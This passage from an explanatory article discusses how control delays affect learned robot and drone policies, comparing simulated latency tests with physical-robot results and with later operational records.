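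Cheap hardware can have much longer delays. In *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026) used the Mini Pupper 2, a four-legged robot that costs about $300. They moved its motors back and forth at several frequencies and found that the measured position lagged the command by 76 ms. This figure isn't directly comparable with the Booster T1's, because it is the lag throughout the movement rather than the delay before movement starts.

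The team trained four kinds of network with delays of 66 to 86 ms and did not give the networks the delay as an input. Only the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network, learned to walk without a special training schedule. A plain feed-forward network needed training in stages, and a gated recurrent unit (GRU) and a transformer failed altogether. Weddington and colleagues argue that a GRU can't carry past commands forward accurately enough. But DAROM's encoder is a GRU, so this probably isn't a general limit of GRUs.

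Even though the delay was known, the simulator's predicted joint positions were off by 0.1 to 1.8 radians. Training a small model for each joint on 390 measurements reduced the error to between 0.003 and 0.03 radians. A latency sweep on the original simulator would have had the right delay but the wrong motor response.

On the physical robot, the LSTM received its joint positions from these learned models instead of from the joint sensors. Only six of its 60 inputs came from real sensors, which measured the body's rotation and tilt. The team halved the command rate to 25 a second because the motors couldn't keep up with a higher rate. The robot walked in every commanded direction, although it drifted slightly clockwise when walking forward.

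Weddington and colleagues fed each network simulated observations and delayed the parts that describe the joints. The network's commands had no effect on later observations, so the robot couldn't fall. The LSTM kept producing a regular stepping rhythm, while the feed-forward network's leg movements became much smaller. The abstract describes the learned gait as robust to an additional 320 ms of delay, but this test didn't involve walking.

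The LSTM tolerates late joint data because it generates most of the rhythm internally. An internal rhythm may be enough for walking on even ground, but it wouldn't help a car merge into traffic, where the right command depends on what other vehicles are doing.

### Failed transfers and simulated delay

In one case, a delay test could have revealed a problem that ordinary simulation missed. *LoComposition* (2026) compares two policies, LP and LEP, for a four-legged robot. LP handled more difficult terrain in simulation but transferred worse to the physical robot. To find out why, the paper tested both policies in simulation again with an extra 20 ms of action delay, which neither had experienced in training. LEP's velocity error rose from 0.19 to 0.26, while LP's nearly tripled, from 0.17 to 0.47.

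LP's gait has all four feet off the ground 22% to 26% of the time, whereas LEP always keeps at least one foot down. A late command is more dangerous when the robot is about to land. LP did better in tests without delay, but one more test at 20 ms of delay would have shown LEP doing better, as it did on the physical robot.

This is good evidence that a latency sweep can expose a fragile policy before anyone puts it on a robot. But the researchers ran the test after seeing the physical results, and with only two policies, a matching order could easily be a coincidence. LP also hits the ground harder, so differences between simulated and real ground contact may have contributed.

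Training with a realistic delay doesn't guarantee a realistic success rate either. Bianco, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation*, trained a drone to fly through a swinging frame. The simulator drew a delay of 30 to 40 ms for each episode, and the policy received its last four commands. The same policy achieved these results:

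| Test | Success rate | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | 99.3% | 1,000 |
| More detailed simulator | 81% | 100 |
| Physical drone | 80% | 10 |

With only ten physical flights, the 95% interval for the real success rate runs from 49% to 94%, so the close match with the more detailed simulator could be luck. But ten flights are enough to reject the first simulator's figure. A drone that really succeeded 99.3% of the time would fail two or more times in only about one in 500 sets of ten flights.

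In both failures, the drone flew too low and hit the bottom edge of the frame. Bianco and colleagues suspect errors in the simulated flight dynamics or in how well the drone followed its commands, but they can't rule out problems with the camera data or the starting position. They didn't vary the delay on the physical drone, so it is unknown whether delay contributed to the failures.

Developers can check a latency sweep the same way. A few physical runs at one delay can reveal a large error in the simulated success rate, but they can't confirm that a high rate is correct. Runs that match the sweep at 20 ms also provide little evidence about 100 ms. In Sandha and colleagues' car tests, for example, both methods completed 20 laps at 20 ms and differed only at longer delays.

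### From trials to everyday operation

None of these experiments compares a latency sweep with the same controller's later performance in everyday operation. Such a comparison would need the original sweep results and a record of each trip's outcome, the policy version used and the age of the data the controller received. Trips made after an update that changes the policy can't be used to check the old sweep.

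Suppose a sweep predicts that a delivery robot will fail on 4% of trips with a delay of 200 ms, and the operator's records contain 100 such trips. That implies about four failures, so twelve would be strong evidence that the sweep underestimated the failure rate under these conditions.

The delay might not cause the failures, though. Long delays may occur mainly on crowded streets, where the robot would fail more often even with a perfect connection. To check, the operator could compare trips with long delays to trips on the same streets at similar times with shorter delays.

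Fallbacks also complicate the comparison with simulation, because they keep the policy from acting at long delays. If the robot stops whenever its data are more than 150 ms old, the records will contain hardly any examples of the policy acting at 200 ms. A low number of accidents would then show that the fallback works, but would show little about whether the sweep was right at 200 ms. The operator would have to count the stops separately.
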